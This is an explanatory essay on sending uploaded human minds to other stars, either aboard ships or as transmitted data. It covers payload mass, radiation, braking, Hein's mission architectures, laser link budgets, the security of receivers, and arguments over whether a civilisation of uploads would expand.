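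The energy needed to run the crew is a minor problem. Running one mind for the 42 years it takes to reach Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed would use as much energy as the kinetic energy of 20 to 80 kilograms of the ship. A waking crew is so heavy because it needs computers, a reactor and radiators. Storing the crew until arrival would remove the need for the reactor, and for the computers too if machines at the destination could build them.

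The 260-tonne probe that Hein designed in 2016 does carry its computer. He assumed that the brain performs 10²⁰ operations a second and put the power needed at anywhere from one megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on how far computers improve. His probe for about 2050 uses 100 megawatts:

- 40 tonnes of computers.
- 100 tonnes of solar cells, at one kilowatt per kilogram.
- 100 tonnes of radiators, also at one kilowatt per kilogram. Heat can leave a ship in a vacuum only as radiation, unless the ship throws away material.
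- 20 tonnes for everything else.

Ten years later, his estimate of the computer's power use looks too high and his estimate of its weight too low. Nvidia's B200 chips would need only about 44 megawatts for 10²⁰ operations a second. But he got 40 tonnes by assuming that computing power per kilogram would rise 100,000-fold from that of an existing supercomputer. Servers with B200 chips have reached only about 5,000-fold, and even that figure is generous because it counts a less precise kind of arithmetic. A computer built from them would weigh about 800 tonnes.

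Hein and Baxter extended the trend and found the whole payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090 if computing per kilogram kept rising about twentyfold every decade. Ordinary chips can probably become only about 200 times more energy-efficient, which would still leave several hundred kilograms of solar cells and radiators. A one-kilogram payload would need hardware as energy-efficient as neurons. At a brain's 20 watts, the solar cells would weigh 20 grams and the radiators another 20.

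Hein points out that this sort of progress creates a "waiting paradox". If each decade of delay makes the ship lighter and cheaper, there is always a reason to put off the launch. Carrying stored minds partly avoids this problem, because a ship could leave now and receive better computer designs by radio on the way.

### Slow clocks and hard launches

Tipler predicted that no living person would ever cross interstellar space. In a paper for a 1997 NASA workshop, which Centauri Dreams quotes, he imagined a 100-gram payload that stores one bit in each atom and could hold 10,000 people at 10²⁰ bits each. His figure per person is thousands of times the 3 to 5 petabytes estimated from neuroscience. His storage density is optimistic, since nobody can yet build a memory that keeps a bit in every atom. On today's drives, 10,000 minds of 3 to 5 petabytes each would weigh 50 to 80 tonnes.

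Tipler also saw that slowing a crew's minds in software could replace *time dilation*, the slowing of clocks that move at close to the speed of light. For the trip to Proxima to feel like one year, a living crew would have to travel at 97% of light speed, which takes about 670 times as much energy per kilogram as travelling at 10%. An uploaded crew could get the same effect at 10% by running its minds 42 times slower than normal, or it could pause them and experience no journey.

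Slowing the crew down saves equipment too, because 42 minds running 42 times slower than normal could take turns on the hardware that one needs at full speed. But a slow crew would react too slowly in an emergency, since an hour would seem to them to pass in less than a minute and a half. Ordinary software would have to fly the ship and speed the crew up when needed.

The writer Giulio Prisco points out in *Why we should send uploaded astronauts on interstellar missions* that an "e-crew" could also survive accelerations that would crush a human body. Tipler adds that the crew wouldn't have to feel the acceleration, because the simulation could keep their weight at or below normal throughout.

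Tolerance of high acceleration matters little on a rocket. At one Earth gravity, which people tolerate easily, a ship would reach a tenth of light speed in five weeks, and no planned engine could come close to sustaining that for so long. Tolerance matters much more on a light sail pushed by a laser from home, because the beam spreads out with distance and the sail has to reach full speed while it is still close. At one gravity, the sail would cover about 300 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun before reaching a tenth of light speed. At 10,000 gravities, roughly what Breakthrough Starshot planned for its tiny probes, it would cover only about 12 times the distance to the Moon. The electronics in guided artillery shells already survive roughly that acceleration.

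But pushing one kilogram that hard takes about 15 terawatts of laser light. Vice's *We Should Upload Human Minds on Stephen Hawking's Interstellar Mission* suggests putting astronauts on Starshot's probes, each of which would weigh a few grams with its sail. The densest memory cards hold about eight terabytes per gram, so one mind would weigh 400 to 600 grams, around a hundred times as much as the whole probe. Uploaded crews would need either much denser storage or a much gentler launch.

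Backups are probably the greatest advantage, because travellers who left copies at home would lose only the voyage if the ship were destroyed. A copy might not count as survival, but Prisco says he would be grateful for his upload to join the first interstellar mission even if it were only a copy of him.

### Centuries of radiation and dust

Prisco's claim that an e-crew wouldn't need radiation shielding is too optimistic, because *cosmic rays*, atomic nuclei that cross the galaxy at almost the speed of light, harm machines too. A reader of Centauri Dreams argued that computers might even need more shielding than people, because a synapse can survive a hit and repair itself, but computer parts a few nanometres across can't.

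Flipped bits in the stored minds are the easier problem. If radiation flipped one bit in ten billion each year, a 4-petabyte mind would accumulate about 3.2 million errors a year. A ship carrying three copies could compare them once a year and correct each error by taking the majority. This would fail only when the same bit had flipped in two copies between checks, which would happen about once in a thousand years. A few wrong bits among 32 quadrillion would hardly affect anyone's personality.

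The machines that do the comparing are harder to preserve. If 1% of a ship's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about two-thirds would still work after 42 years, but fewer than 2% after 400. Hein and Baxter propose switching the computer off during the cruise, which would prevent some of the damage, though cosmic rays would still hit the circuits. They also suggest using robots to replace broken modules with spares and eventually make new modules. The problem is far worse for living crews. Hein and colleagues report that keeping a generation ship 99.99% reliable would mean replacing three parts every second, or about 38 billion over 400 years.

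Small payloads need very heavy shielding for their size. Matching the protection of the Earth's atmosphere takes about 1.3 metres of iron, which would weigh more than 100 tonnes around a box half a metre across. Thin shielding helps less than one might expect, because a cosmic ray that strikes metal produces a shower of new particles. Hippke notes that protection against cosmic rays and dust sets a minimum mass for even the most miniaturised probe. It would make more sense to use the mass for extra copies of the minds and spare chips. The same reader suggested spreading the copies over several machines, millions of kilometres apart along the ship's path, so that no single accident could destroy them all.

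The thin gas between the stars is another source of radiation, because the ship runs into it at full speed. According to *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight*, this radiation would degrade the electronics of a Starshot probe within hours. It is less of a problem for a bigger ship, since at a tenth of light speed less than a millimetre of aluminium stops a hydrogen nucleus.

Dust is more dangerous. A one-milligram grain would hit a ship at that speed with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. Prisco cites engineers who compare dust impacts to small nuclear explosions, but that would take a pebble of several grams, which must be very rare. A software crew does help here, because a ship without living quarters can be long and thin, so it would meet fewer grains and need only a small shield at the front.

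### Stopping, and starting an industry

A probe that a laser has pushed from home can't use the same laser to brake. At a fifth of light speed, Starshot's probes would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 40 minutes and then leave the target system for good, so an uploaded crew on board would have very little time there.

Hein proposes braking with magnetic and electric sails. A magnetic sail is a huge superconducting loop whose field pushes against the charged gas between the stars, and an electric sail does something similar with long charged wires. Neither needs fuel, but nobody has tried one on an interstellar flight. Hein and Baxter describe another solution from *StarCall*, a story by Baxter. The first probe uses a fusion engine to stop, then builds a station that slows later ships with a beam. Because they needn't carry fuel for stopping, they can bring far more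 cargo.

Stored minds can't do anything on arrival until a computer runs them. The ship has to bring that computer, which with today's technology would weigh hundreds of tonnes per mind, or bring a small factory that can build more factories and eventually computers. If a factory weighing 100 tonnes could double its mass every year, it would reach ten million tonnes in about 17 years. If it doubled every five years, it would take more than 80.

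The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can, in principle, build a complete copy of itself if it has a set of instructions, one part that copies the instructions and another that builds whatever they describe. So far, robots have copied themselves only by assembling prefabricated parts. A factory at another star would have to start with rock and ice whose composition its designers could only partly know. Hein and Baxter point out that heating crushed rock until it sticks together works almost anywhere but gives fairly weak material, while strong, pure metals need specialised equipment for each ore.

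Computer chips would probably be the hardest thing to make at the destination, so it would make sense to carry them on the ship and make the heavy, simple parts, such as beams, mirrors and radiators, from local material. That works well if a mind needs a few kilograms of chips, but not if it needs hundreds of tonnes. On today's hardware, an uploaded crew would save almost no mass over living passengers, unless its members were willing to stay in storage until the factories could make chips.

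### One ship or two

Hein (2014), in *Transcendence Going Interstellar*, set out several ways to arrange such a mission. In his architecture A, everything travels together:

1. One ship leaves with the stored minds and a *replicator*, a set of machines that can build more machinery from local material.
2. On arrival, the replicator builds a colony and whatever is needed to give the travellers bodies.
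3. The travellers take up life in the colony.

Hein imagines a small group of uploads waking first to survey the system and debate what to do. They would then mine and build until they had enough computers to run the others. This plan gives the mission human judgement from the start, but the ship must carry at least one computer large enough to run a mind.

In Architecture B, the replicator leaves first and builds the colony. A second ship brings the minds, possibly only after a signal confirms that the colony works. This ship can use a different, faster engine, which shortens the time its passengers are at risk.

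The delay depends on how cautious the travellers are. If the replicator flies to Proxima at 5% of light speed and needs 50 years to build the colony, it arrives in year 85 and finishes in year 135. If the minds wait to hear that the colony is finished and then travel at 10%, they arrive in year 182. If they leave as soon as they hear that the replicator has landed, in year 89, they arrive in year 132, just before the colony is ready. Under architecture A, with one ship at 5%, they would wake in a finished colony in year 135. B also uses less energy than sending everything at 10%, because machinery has a quarter as much kinetic energy per kilogram at 5%.

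Hein's main argument for B is that it reduces the risk posed by a failure to build the colony. That matters a great deal for living passengers, who would die, but less for uploads with copies at home, who lose a ship and some time in either case. Uploading therefore makes the simpler architecture more acceptable, at least to travellers who trust their backups. Hein also describes an architecture C, which replaces the second ship with a beam of data.

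### Bodies at the other end

In both A and B, Hein's travellers end up with living bodies. The genetic instructions for a body take up only about 1.5 gigabytes, far less than the data for a mind, but a body grown from them would be a newborn with an untrained brain. Restoring the traveller would mean setting about 170 trillion synapses in living tissue to match the stored record, without killing the tissue. At a million synapses a second, this would take more than five years. Scanning a brain would extend what microscopes do now, but writing one is much further from anything that exists, so a crew that wanted to walk around on arrival would probably use robot bodies, or wait a very long time for living ones.

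Sending frozen embryos avoids that problem because nobody in particular has to be brought back. Embryos weigh very little, and space would keep them cold. But the ship would need artificial wombs, and biologists have kept human embryos growing in a laboratory for only about two weeks. Somebody would also have to bring up the children. A little culture can appear without much help from adults, as when deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language in the 1970s. But Hein and Baxter cite a prediction by the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall that a group of children stranded without adults would die out.

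Hein's hybrid scheme sends embryos and uploads together. The uploads could act as parents and teachers through robots, which would solve the worst problem of an embryo ship. They would also gain living descendants without anyone having to write a mind into a brain. Of all his schemes for bringing living people to another star, this one would need the fewest advances in biology.

Radiation would damage frozen embryos more than stored data. On its way to Mars, NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.7 sieverts of radiation a year. An unshielded flight of 42 years would deliver about 28 sieverts, and a dose of around 5 at once kills about half of the adults who receive it. Frozen cells can't repair their DNA, so the damage would build up until somebody thawed them. The ship could carry a digital copy of each genome and print fresh DNA on arrival. The first machine to print DNA from data worked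 in 2017, though very inefficiently.

Sleeping adults would face the same radiation and weigh much more. Hein and colleagues expect that a hibernating crew would have to wake at intervals, so the ship would still need living quarters. They rank the sleeper ship as the least safe of the five kinds they compare, because nobody knows what long hibernation does to a person. They rank the ship of digital minds second safest, after sending the travellers as data. That ranking seems to cover only the flight. If destructive scanning kills the person it copies, all the digital ship's passengers would die before it leaves, which would make it by far the most dangerous of the five.

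## Could minds be sent between stars as signals?

An uploaded mind would be a file that a beam of light or radio could carry. The journey to Proxima Centauri would take four and a quarter years, instead of the 42 a ship would need at a tenth of light speed, and the travellers would experience none of it. But the destination would need a receiver and a computer that can run the uploaded minds.

Moravec described this kind of travel in *Mind Children*. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the book describes a future in which people can copy their consciousness into software and download it, at the speed of light, into a mechanical body. Scheffer (1994), in *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi Paradox*, estimated that sending a mind by radio would cost many orders of magnitude less than moving matter, even including the energy and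 antennas. He concluded that a young civilisation would rather join an existing galactic civilisation than settle the galaxy itself, so each galaxy probably has at most one advanced civilisation. This argument doesn't apply to the first civilisation, which has nobody to join and must send its hardware out at less than the speed of light.

In Architecture C, the third of Hein's mission plans, a slow ship first carries a replicator to the target star. The replicator builds receiver dishes and a machine that can assemble objects molecule by molecule. The data for equipment and people then follows at light speed. Hein calls this teleportation because he wants his travellers to end up in living bodies. Travellers content to remain software would need only the dishes and a computer.

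### How big is the file?

Hein was partly answering *Travelling by Teleportation* (Roberts, Nelms and colleagues, 2012), a paper by four physics students at the University of Leicester. The students started from the *Bekenstein bound*, the most information that physics allows in a region of a given size and energy, which for a brain is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The traveller's genome added almost nothing to this, and they concluded that transmission would take 4.85 × 10¹⁵ years. Hein objected that a description down to the quantum level is unnecessary, and preferred 10²² to 10²⁷ bits, the range for a description of the brain's molecules.

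A file holding only the wiring and the state of each synapse would be far smaller, at 3 to 5 petabytes. Hippke calculates less than a tenth of a petabyte, from 150 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each, but this leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. He allows a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁷ bits, and 3 to 5 petabytes is near the top.

| What the file describes | Bits | Time at 3 × 10¹⁹ bits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
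|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring and synapse state | 2.4–4 × 10¹⁶ | About a millisecond | 9 to 15 months |
| Molecules | 10²² to 10²⁷ | 6 minutes to 1 year | 320,000 to 32 billion years |
| Everything, to the quantum limit | 2.6 × 10⁴² | 3 × 10¹⁵ years | 8 × 10²⁵ years |

The faster rate, which Roberts and colleagues used and Hein borrowed, is far too high. The students had a radio band half a gigahertz wide, but they treated every hertz as a separate channel carrying billions of signals a second. The standard formula for a channel's capacity is its bandwidth times log₂(1 + S), where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. With the students' ratio of 1,000, it gives about 5 gigabits a second. (Hein gives an hour to ten years for the molecular file, which doesn't follow from his own figures.)

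At 5 gigabits a second, the smallest file would take two to three months to send, and even the smallest file with molecular detail would take about 63,000 years. Travel by beam is therefore practical only if wiring and synapse state are enough to reproduce a person. Carrying the molecular file by ship would not help much either, because storing 10²² bits would take about 2,000 tonnes of today's drives. Sending the living person would be easier, at 100 tonnes of ship per passenger.

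### Getting a gigabit across four light years

Even a laser beam spreads out as it travels, and over interstellar distances nearly all of its light misses the receiver. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, gives the received power as:

Pᵣ = Pₜ Aₜ Aᵣ / (λ² r²)

Pₜ is the transmitter's power, Aₜ and Aᵣ are the areas of the transmitting and receiving mirrors, λ is the wavelength and r is the distance. From Proxima, a 10-watt infrared laser with a one-metre mirror would deliver about two photons a second to a 10-metre telescope on Earth.

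Sending minds outwards is easier, because the big equipment can stay at home. Suppose that the home system has a transmitting array one kilometre across, the replicator has built a 10-metre telescope at Proxima, and the laser's wavelength is one micrometre:

1. The two areas are about 785,000 and 79 square metres. Putting them into the formula with a distance of 4 × 10¹⁶ metres shows that the telescope catches about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the light.
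2. At a cautious one bit per photon, a gigabit a second takes a billion photons a second. Each carries 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the telescope must receive 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts.
3. The laser must therefore emit about 5 kilowatts, or 5 millionths of a joule per bit.
4. A mind of 3 to 5 petabytes takes 35,000 to 58,000 kilowatt-hours to send, before losses in the laser.

Bringing one kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes 125 million kilowatt-hours, at least 2,000 times as much energy as the beam that would transmit a mind. Today's drives would need to weigh 5 to 8 kilograms to store a mind, so the ship would use about 17,000 times as much energy as the beam, even without counting the energy needed to brake.

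Almost all of the beam's energy is wasted. The experiment in *Communicating at a record 14.5 bits per received photon* (2025) needed 8.84 × 10⁻²¹ joules of received light per bit, about three times the Landauer limit at room temperature. At that efficiency, receiving a mind would take about a third of a millijoule of light.

Radio would need far more power unless the dishes were enormous. With the same two mirrors, a wavelength of 3.6 centimetres and a receiver cooled to 20 kelvin, a gigabit link would need at least 6 gigawatts. Cutting that back to 5 kilowatts would take dishes about 33 times as wide at both ends.

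The light from all parts of a kilometre-wide laser transmitter must stay in phase to within a fraction of a wavelength, whereas a receiving array can add up the light that each telescope collects. The beam would be about 50,000 kilometres across at Proxima, four times the width of the Earth, so the senders must aim at where the receiver will be four years later. Seen from Proxima, the Sun would be directly behind the laser and would send the telescope over a thousand times more photons than the laser would. A filter that passes only the laser's colour could block nearly all of the sunlight.

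Designs for actual probes would send data much more slowly. The swarm of tiny craft in *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) would send home 0.9 kilobits a second, so transmitting one mind would take around a million years. Bailer-Jones cites a 2016 design by Lubin that would send 390 megabits a second, or one mind every two to three years, but it needs receivers on Earth equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres wide.

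### Lenses, relays and a network

Hippke (2020), in *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing*, proposes using a star as part of the telescope. The Sun's gravity, for example, bends passing light towards a line of focus that begins 548 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A one-metre telescope on that line collects as much of a distant laser's light as an ordinary telescope tens of kilometres wide. A gigabit link would need about a kilowatt, and sending a mind would take 7,000 to 11,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's electricity for an American household. Travellers to Proxima would use that star's lens, which is about a third as strong as the Sun's and has a line of focus that begins at about a fifth of the distance.

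The telescope has to stay within about 10 centimetres of the right spot, which moves as the transmitter orbits its star. Hippke thinks this is feasible with 2020 technology. By his figures, if the transmitter is as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun, the telescope would have to fly a circle about 600,000 kilometres in radius once a year. Staying on that track would mean changing velocity by about 750 metres a second every year. NASA's Dawn probe, which had an unusually efficient engine, changed its velocity by about 11 kilometres a second over its whole life, which would be enough for about 15 years.

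Gertz and Marcy (2022), in *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes*, doubt that anyone would use the lens, partly because the planets pull the Sun around by about a million kilometres over several years. They calculate that without the lens, if a one-metre launcher in our solar system sent a beam to a one-square-metre receiver at Alpha Centauri, the receiver would catch one photon in 2 × 10²⁰. Using the energy from 100 kilograms of uranium, the beam would deliver about 20 trillion bits. They give this as 20 terabytes, but it is actually 2.5 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the data in a mind.

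Their solution is a chain of about 420 relays, one every hundredth of a light year. Each hop needs 420² times less power than the direct beam, so the whole chain needs 420 times less. If one relay failed, its neighbours could skip it, though the data rate would fall to a quarter. But the chain requires placing and powering 420 spacecraft in interstellar space, and Hippke estimates that matching one gravitational lens would take at least 10,000 relays. For a single route, one large transmitter at home looks simpler than either a relay chain or a gravitational lens.

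Relays make more sense once several stars already have stations. A direct beam to a star 100 light years away would need about 550 times the power of the Proxima link. Sending the signal in 24 hops, each the distance to Proxima, would need only 24 times the power in total. In Hippke's relay network, each station stores what it receives and forwards it when the next link is free, while a second probe nearer each star does the exploring. He presents the network as a guide to where astronomers might look for alien relays, assuming that other civilisations exist, explore and value data.

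### Beam or parcel?

Data can also be sent on a physical object, which can take less energy than a beam. *Does ET Use Snail Mail?* reports a 2004 calculation by Christopher Rose and Gregory Wright that sending a message this way might take about a trillionth of the energy of broadcasting it by radio. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that a parcel's data rate is inversely proportional to distance, because the parcel takes longer to arrive, whereas a beam's falls with the square of the distance.

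Whether it is better to send minds by parcel or by beam depends on how densely a civilisation can store data. Speeding up a gram to a tenth of light speed and stopping it again takes 9 × 10¹¹ joules, if braking takes as much energy as launching. A parcel therefore uses less energy per bit than the 5-kilowatt beam only if it holds more than about 21 petabytes per gram, some 2,700 times as much as today's best memory cards. DNA holds about 3,000 times more than this threshold, so storage that dense is possible.

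Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, suggest writing data into long molecules of carbon and fluorine, and estimate a density of 10²³ bits per gram including the packaging. A 5-petabyte mind would weigh 0.4 micrograms, and sending it to Proxima would take about as much energy as boiling a litre of water. They expected a beam focused by a gravitational lens to deliver even more bits per joule, but Hippke's infrared lens link delivers about a million, compared with about 10¹¹ for the molecules.

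A parcel this light would still need a shield against gas and dust. For a rod two centimetres wide, the front shield weighs about 9 grams. Accelerating and stopping that much mass takes as much energy as beaming 40 to 65 minds, so a parcel saves energy only if it carries more minds than that.

The beam's bigger weakness is the time it would take to send many minds. At a gigabit a second, a thousand settlers would take 760 to 1,270 years, and all eight billion people now alive would take 6 to 10 billion years. Stored in Hippke and colleagues' molecules, those eight billion minds would weigh 2 or 3 kilograms. A faster beam would help, but Hippke finds that a terabit a second needs megawatts of power and better light detectors than exist today, even with a lens. It would make sense for a founding population to go by ship and for individuals to follow by beam.

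### After the first probe

The beam saves time as well as energy, but only once the hardware is in place. In the earlier comparison of Hein's plans, the replicator finished its colony in year 135, and travellers who waited for confirmation before following by ship arrived in year 182. A beam would get them there by about year 145, including the time to download one mind. If they trusted the replicator, they could transmit before it finished, timing the signal to reach Proxima just as the receiver was ready.

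After that, each extra traveller costs thousands of dollars' worth of electricity rather than a share of a starship. The same telescopes can work in both directions, so people could visit and come home, which no crew of a 400-year generation ship could do. If the home system had kept a copy of a visitor's mind from before the trip to Proxima, the colony could send back only what had changed since.

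Sending a file doesn't erase the original, so sending a mind would create a second copy unless somebody prevented it. The original could carry on at home, and whether the copy is the same person depends on one's view of identity. Someone who wanted only one of them to live at a time would have to pause the original during the journey. Deleting it safely would mean waiting for news that the copy had woken up, which would take at least eight and a half years even for the nearest star.

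However, a civilisation can beam minds only to places where its own machines have already arrived, or where somebody else is willing to receive them. The speed of its ships therefore still limits how fast it can expand into new territory.

### Who runs the receiver?

A traveller who arrives as a file depends on whoever controls the receiving computer. That owner might never run the file, or might run a thousand copies and edit them to be obedient. Hanson fears that criminals could copy a stolen upload and force the copies to work. The danger is greater here because friends at home would not hear of it for over four years, and their response would take as long again to arrive. The receiver's owner might be an AI built from scratch that had spent decades alone, or colonists whose politics had changed since the last message.

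The poster *A More Practical Sort of Interstellar Travel?* proposes beaming human genomes to nearby stars in the hope that whoever receives them will build people, partly as insurance against a global catastrophe. This is an extreme case of trusting the receiver, since the resulting people would have no say in who raised them or why.

Anybody with a good telescope inside that 50,000-kilometre beam could also steal a copy of the traveller by recording the signal, and every relay on a longer route would hold a copy. Encrypting the file with a key that the first probe carried out would protect against both, unless someone kept a recording until better computers could break the code. Scheffer thought that eavesdropping on radio traffic would probably be futile. Hippke adds that if the senders used the most efficient quantum encoding, an eavesdropper with an ordinary receiver could recover only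 about 10% of the content.

Transmission errors are easier to deal with than theft. Bailer-Jones cites a design for a Starshot probe's link that gets one bit in a thousand wrong, which would damage about one in six of a mind's synapse records. Roberts and colleagues assumed a simple code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair one error in each group of seven. That code would reduce the damage to about one synapse record in a thousand, and better codes would reduce it much further. Since requesting and receiving a missing piece would take eight and a half years, the senders must include all the spare data in advance. They also need to spread it over weeks or months, because one day of lost contact at a gigabit a second would lose about 11 terabytes.

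A colony that runs minds sent from home also takes a risk. Hippke notes an argument that even receiving an alien message could threaten a civilisation's existence, because nobody can be sure the message has been made safe. The colony would have a similar problem, since a digital signature could show who had sent the file but not what the new arrival intended to do.

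## Would a civilisation of uploads spread or stay at home?

Uploads could travel by beam to any star where their machines had already built a receiver, but their civilisation would first have to want to send machines there. Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* that uploading would remove the desire to expand, which writers on space travel often take for granted because life on Earth has spread almost everywhere it could. He contrasts an expansionist civilisation (his "empire-state"), which keeps settling new star systems, with a compact one (his "city-state"), which stays around one star or a few and improves its efficiency. He expects the compact kind to prevail.

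### Losing the urge to spread

Animals move into new territory because ancestors who did so left more young. Ćirković thinks minds that have shed their biological motives will lose this urge to spread, and that most people who expect uploading should agree, since they already explain human behaviour by evolution. He also expects the economic reasons for expansion to disappear, because machines that build things molecule by molecule would get far more out of the matter at home. Religious fervour and a sense of moral superiority drove some past empires, but he doubts that either would drive such an advanced civilisation.

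He also thinks expansion isn't worth it. By his reading of history, Spain and Portugal lost more on their colonies than they gained. He adds that a force big enough to colonise the stars could turn on its own citizens, and that settlers would ruin living planets. To guard against that last risk, NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft so that it couldn't carry microbes to Jupiter's moon Europa. A compact civilisation could still study the galaxy through huge telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad.

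The comparison with Spanish colonisation is weak because Spain had to conquer inhabited lands and then govern them from across an ocean. Most star systems may be uninhabited, and no government could rule one from four light years away.

The argument about motives also has a gap, because losing a biological reason to go doesn't give uploads a reason to stay, and the trip might be easy enough for them to make on a whim. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, Ćirković's own main example, uploaded citizens easily copy themselves and send the copies through space without any biological urge to do so.

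### Four thousand years for a message

Distance is a more solid obstacle. Ćirković argues that beyond some size, a civilisation that computes will lose efficiency because of delay, limited bandwidth and noise. Delay matters more the faster its minds run. A signal takes 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, which a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would experience as 4,200 years. Waiting for a reply would take 8,400 subjective years, longer than all of written history.

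Suppose that people in a community want their messages to arrive within what feels to them like a day. The community can then be no wider than one light-day divided by its clock speed:

| Clock speed | How far a message gets in one subjective day | How long a message to Proxima seems to take |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times ours | 26 million km, a sixth of the way to the Sun | 4,200 years |
| Same as ours | 26 billion km, nearly six times as far as Neptune | 4.2 years |
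| 1,000 times slower | 2.7 light years | A day and a half |

Fast minds would therefore live close together. This limits the size of each community but not the number of communities, and whether a civilisation would want more of them depends on what it values. Sandberg and colleagues point out that very distant settlements add little if a civilisation values knowledge shared by everybody, but that distance doesn't reduce a settlement's worth if it values the happiness or beauty of the lives in each place. Limited bandwidth would also make sharing difficult. A gigabit link to Proxima would take months to transmit a single mind, so a colony of billions could share almost none of its thoughts with home.

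Uploads could also pause during the wait, which Sandberg and colleagues think should make a software civilisation very patient. Pausing works best if everybody does it together. If an upload went to Proxima by beam and came straight back, friends who had kept running at high speed at home would have experienced 8,400 years in its absence.

### Smart's inward path

In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2011), the futurist John Smart takes the case for staying put much further, proposing that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers until it ends up in something like a black hole, where nobody outside can observe it. He later summarised the idea as "our destiny is density" in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021).

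Smart's evidence is a trend for complexity to grow in smaller and smaller regions of space. Matter filled the early universe. Complexity then grew in galaxies, and later on planets around suitable stars, where microbes live miles underground and miles up in the air. More complex cells occupy a thinner layer near the surface, human civilisation occupies less than that, and its most complex part is in cities. Smart expects intelligent machines to take up only a small part of the cities, at least to begin with. He thinks black holes may be ideal places to compute and to harvest energy. Time also passes more slowly near them than in the universe outside, so their inhabitants could reach the distant future quickly and perhaps merge with other civilisations that had done the same.

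Smart compares this to the growth of an embryo, which goes through much the same stages every time. Civilisations that stayed outside would be "developmental failures", and he expects them to be very rare. But an embryo develops reliably because natural selection has tested its genes over many generations. Civilisations would be equally predictable only if a similar process had shaped the universe, so Smart suggests that universes reproduce. Nobody has evidence that they do, and he accepts that proving his hypothesis may be impossible with today's science.

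The trend also describes only the most complex thing that exists at each time. Bacteria still live in deep rock long after brains evolved, and a civilisation's cleverest minds could likewise live in a tiny space while its simple machines mined asteroids around 10,000 stars. Smart replies that phases of outward growth are brief and always stop at some limit. He may be right, but he expects robots to colonise our solar system soon, and he gives no reason why growth should stop before the next star.

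Two things count against living at black holes. The expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies apart for good, so only civilisations in the same group of galaxies could ever merge. And while the inhabitants experienced a single year, outsiders might have a million years to take everything around the black hole.

### What would more stars be good for?

A civilisation of uploads would have reason to spread because almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. One that wants happy minds needs energy to run them, and one that wants knowledge needs computers to find it and somewhere to store it. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect nearly all civilisations to want more resources, whatever their ultimate goals. The exceptions are civilisations with goals they can complete. One that wanted a billion people to live perfect lives would have all it needed at one star.

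Ćirković expects better efficiency to reduce the need for resources, but it often increases their use. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this in 1865, when better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Computing has followed the same pattern so far, with the AI industry's electricity use rising even as chips have become far more energy-efficient.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes SpaceX's proposal for up to a million satellites, each carrying about 120 kilowatts of computers, or up to 120 gigawatts in all. In the long term, the company wants to build them from lunar material and add 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, which is 25 to 50 times the power humanity uses now. These are only ambitions, as Ivliev acknowledges, but companies would hardly have them if efficient chips had satisfied the demand for computing.

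Even a civilisation that wanted more energy would not need another star for a long time. If humanity's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 1,500 years to reach the Sun's whole output. Settling other stars would then prolong growth by surprisingly little. Suppose a population has filled its home system, keeps growing by 1% a year, and settles every star it can reach at a tenth of the speed of light. Ivliev's figure is about 10,000 stars within 100 light years. The settlers would reach the last of these after 1,000 years, when the population would need 22,000 times the resources of the home system. Its needs would already have exceeded the resources of the settled stars after about 900 years. Even if the settlers travelled at the speed of light, this would happen within about 1,800 years.

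So both kinds of civilisation must soon stop growing, and expansion determines only how much they have when they stop. That amount should matter a great deal to someone who wants as many good lives as possible, but starships are not worth building just to escape crowding.

### Backups among the stars

Safety is a reason to spread that doesn't depend on growth. Ivliev puts it as an inequality:

pV > c

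Here p is the chance, per billion years, that one disaster destroys a civilisation with no copies elsewhere, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the share of its energy budget that the copies use. If V equals its whole energy budget and p is one in a thousand, the civilisation should be willing to use up to a thousandth of its budget on copies.

The actual energy needed could be far lower. Ivliev imagines a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light, which has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy. Sending one to each of the 10,000 nearest stars would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in just over six hours, not counting losses.

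The inequality leaves out the chance that a copy can restore anything. With today's data drives, a 10-kilogram probe could carry one or two minds, but not a factory to build them a computer. Storing one bit per atom would leave plenty of room for the factory, but nobody can build such storage yet. A civilisation could also get much of the protection more easily by hiding copies in comets far from its own sun. That would guard against most accidents, though probably not against a war or a hostile AI that could search the comets.

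A backup at another star would be harder to attack, and the distance that slows communication with it would also give it years of warning. Harmful software could still reach it by radio, so a backup would be safest if it received no transmissions.

### Six hours of sunlight

The price of spreading falls enormously once a civilisation controls its star. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take for humanity to send replicating probes to every galaxy it could reach:

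1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet.
2. They turn the material into more collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. Each batch takes five years and supplies power to mine the next, so the work speeds up until Mercury is gone, after 31 years.
3. The finished swarm powers launchers, such as magnetic guns or lasers, which throw probes straight at other galaxies. The launchers waste half their energy and the collectors two-thirds.
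4. Each probe carries a fusion rocket to stop itself and a 30-gram replicator that starts building when it lands.

Each probe has a mass of 15 tonnes, including its fusion rocket and fuel. Launching two probes at each of 760 million galaxies, at 80% of the speed of light, would take 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. Including losses, the launches would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours.

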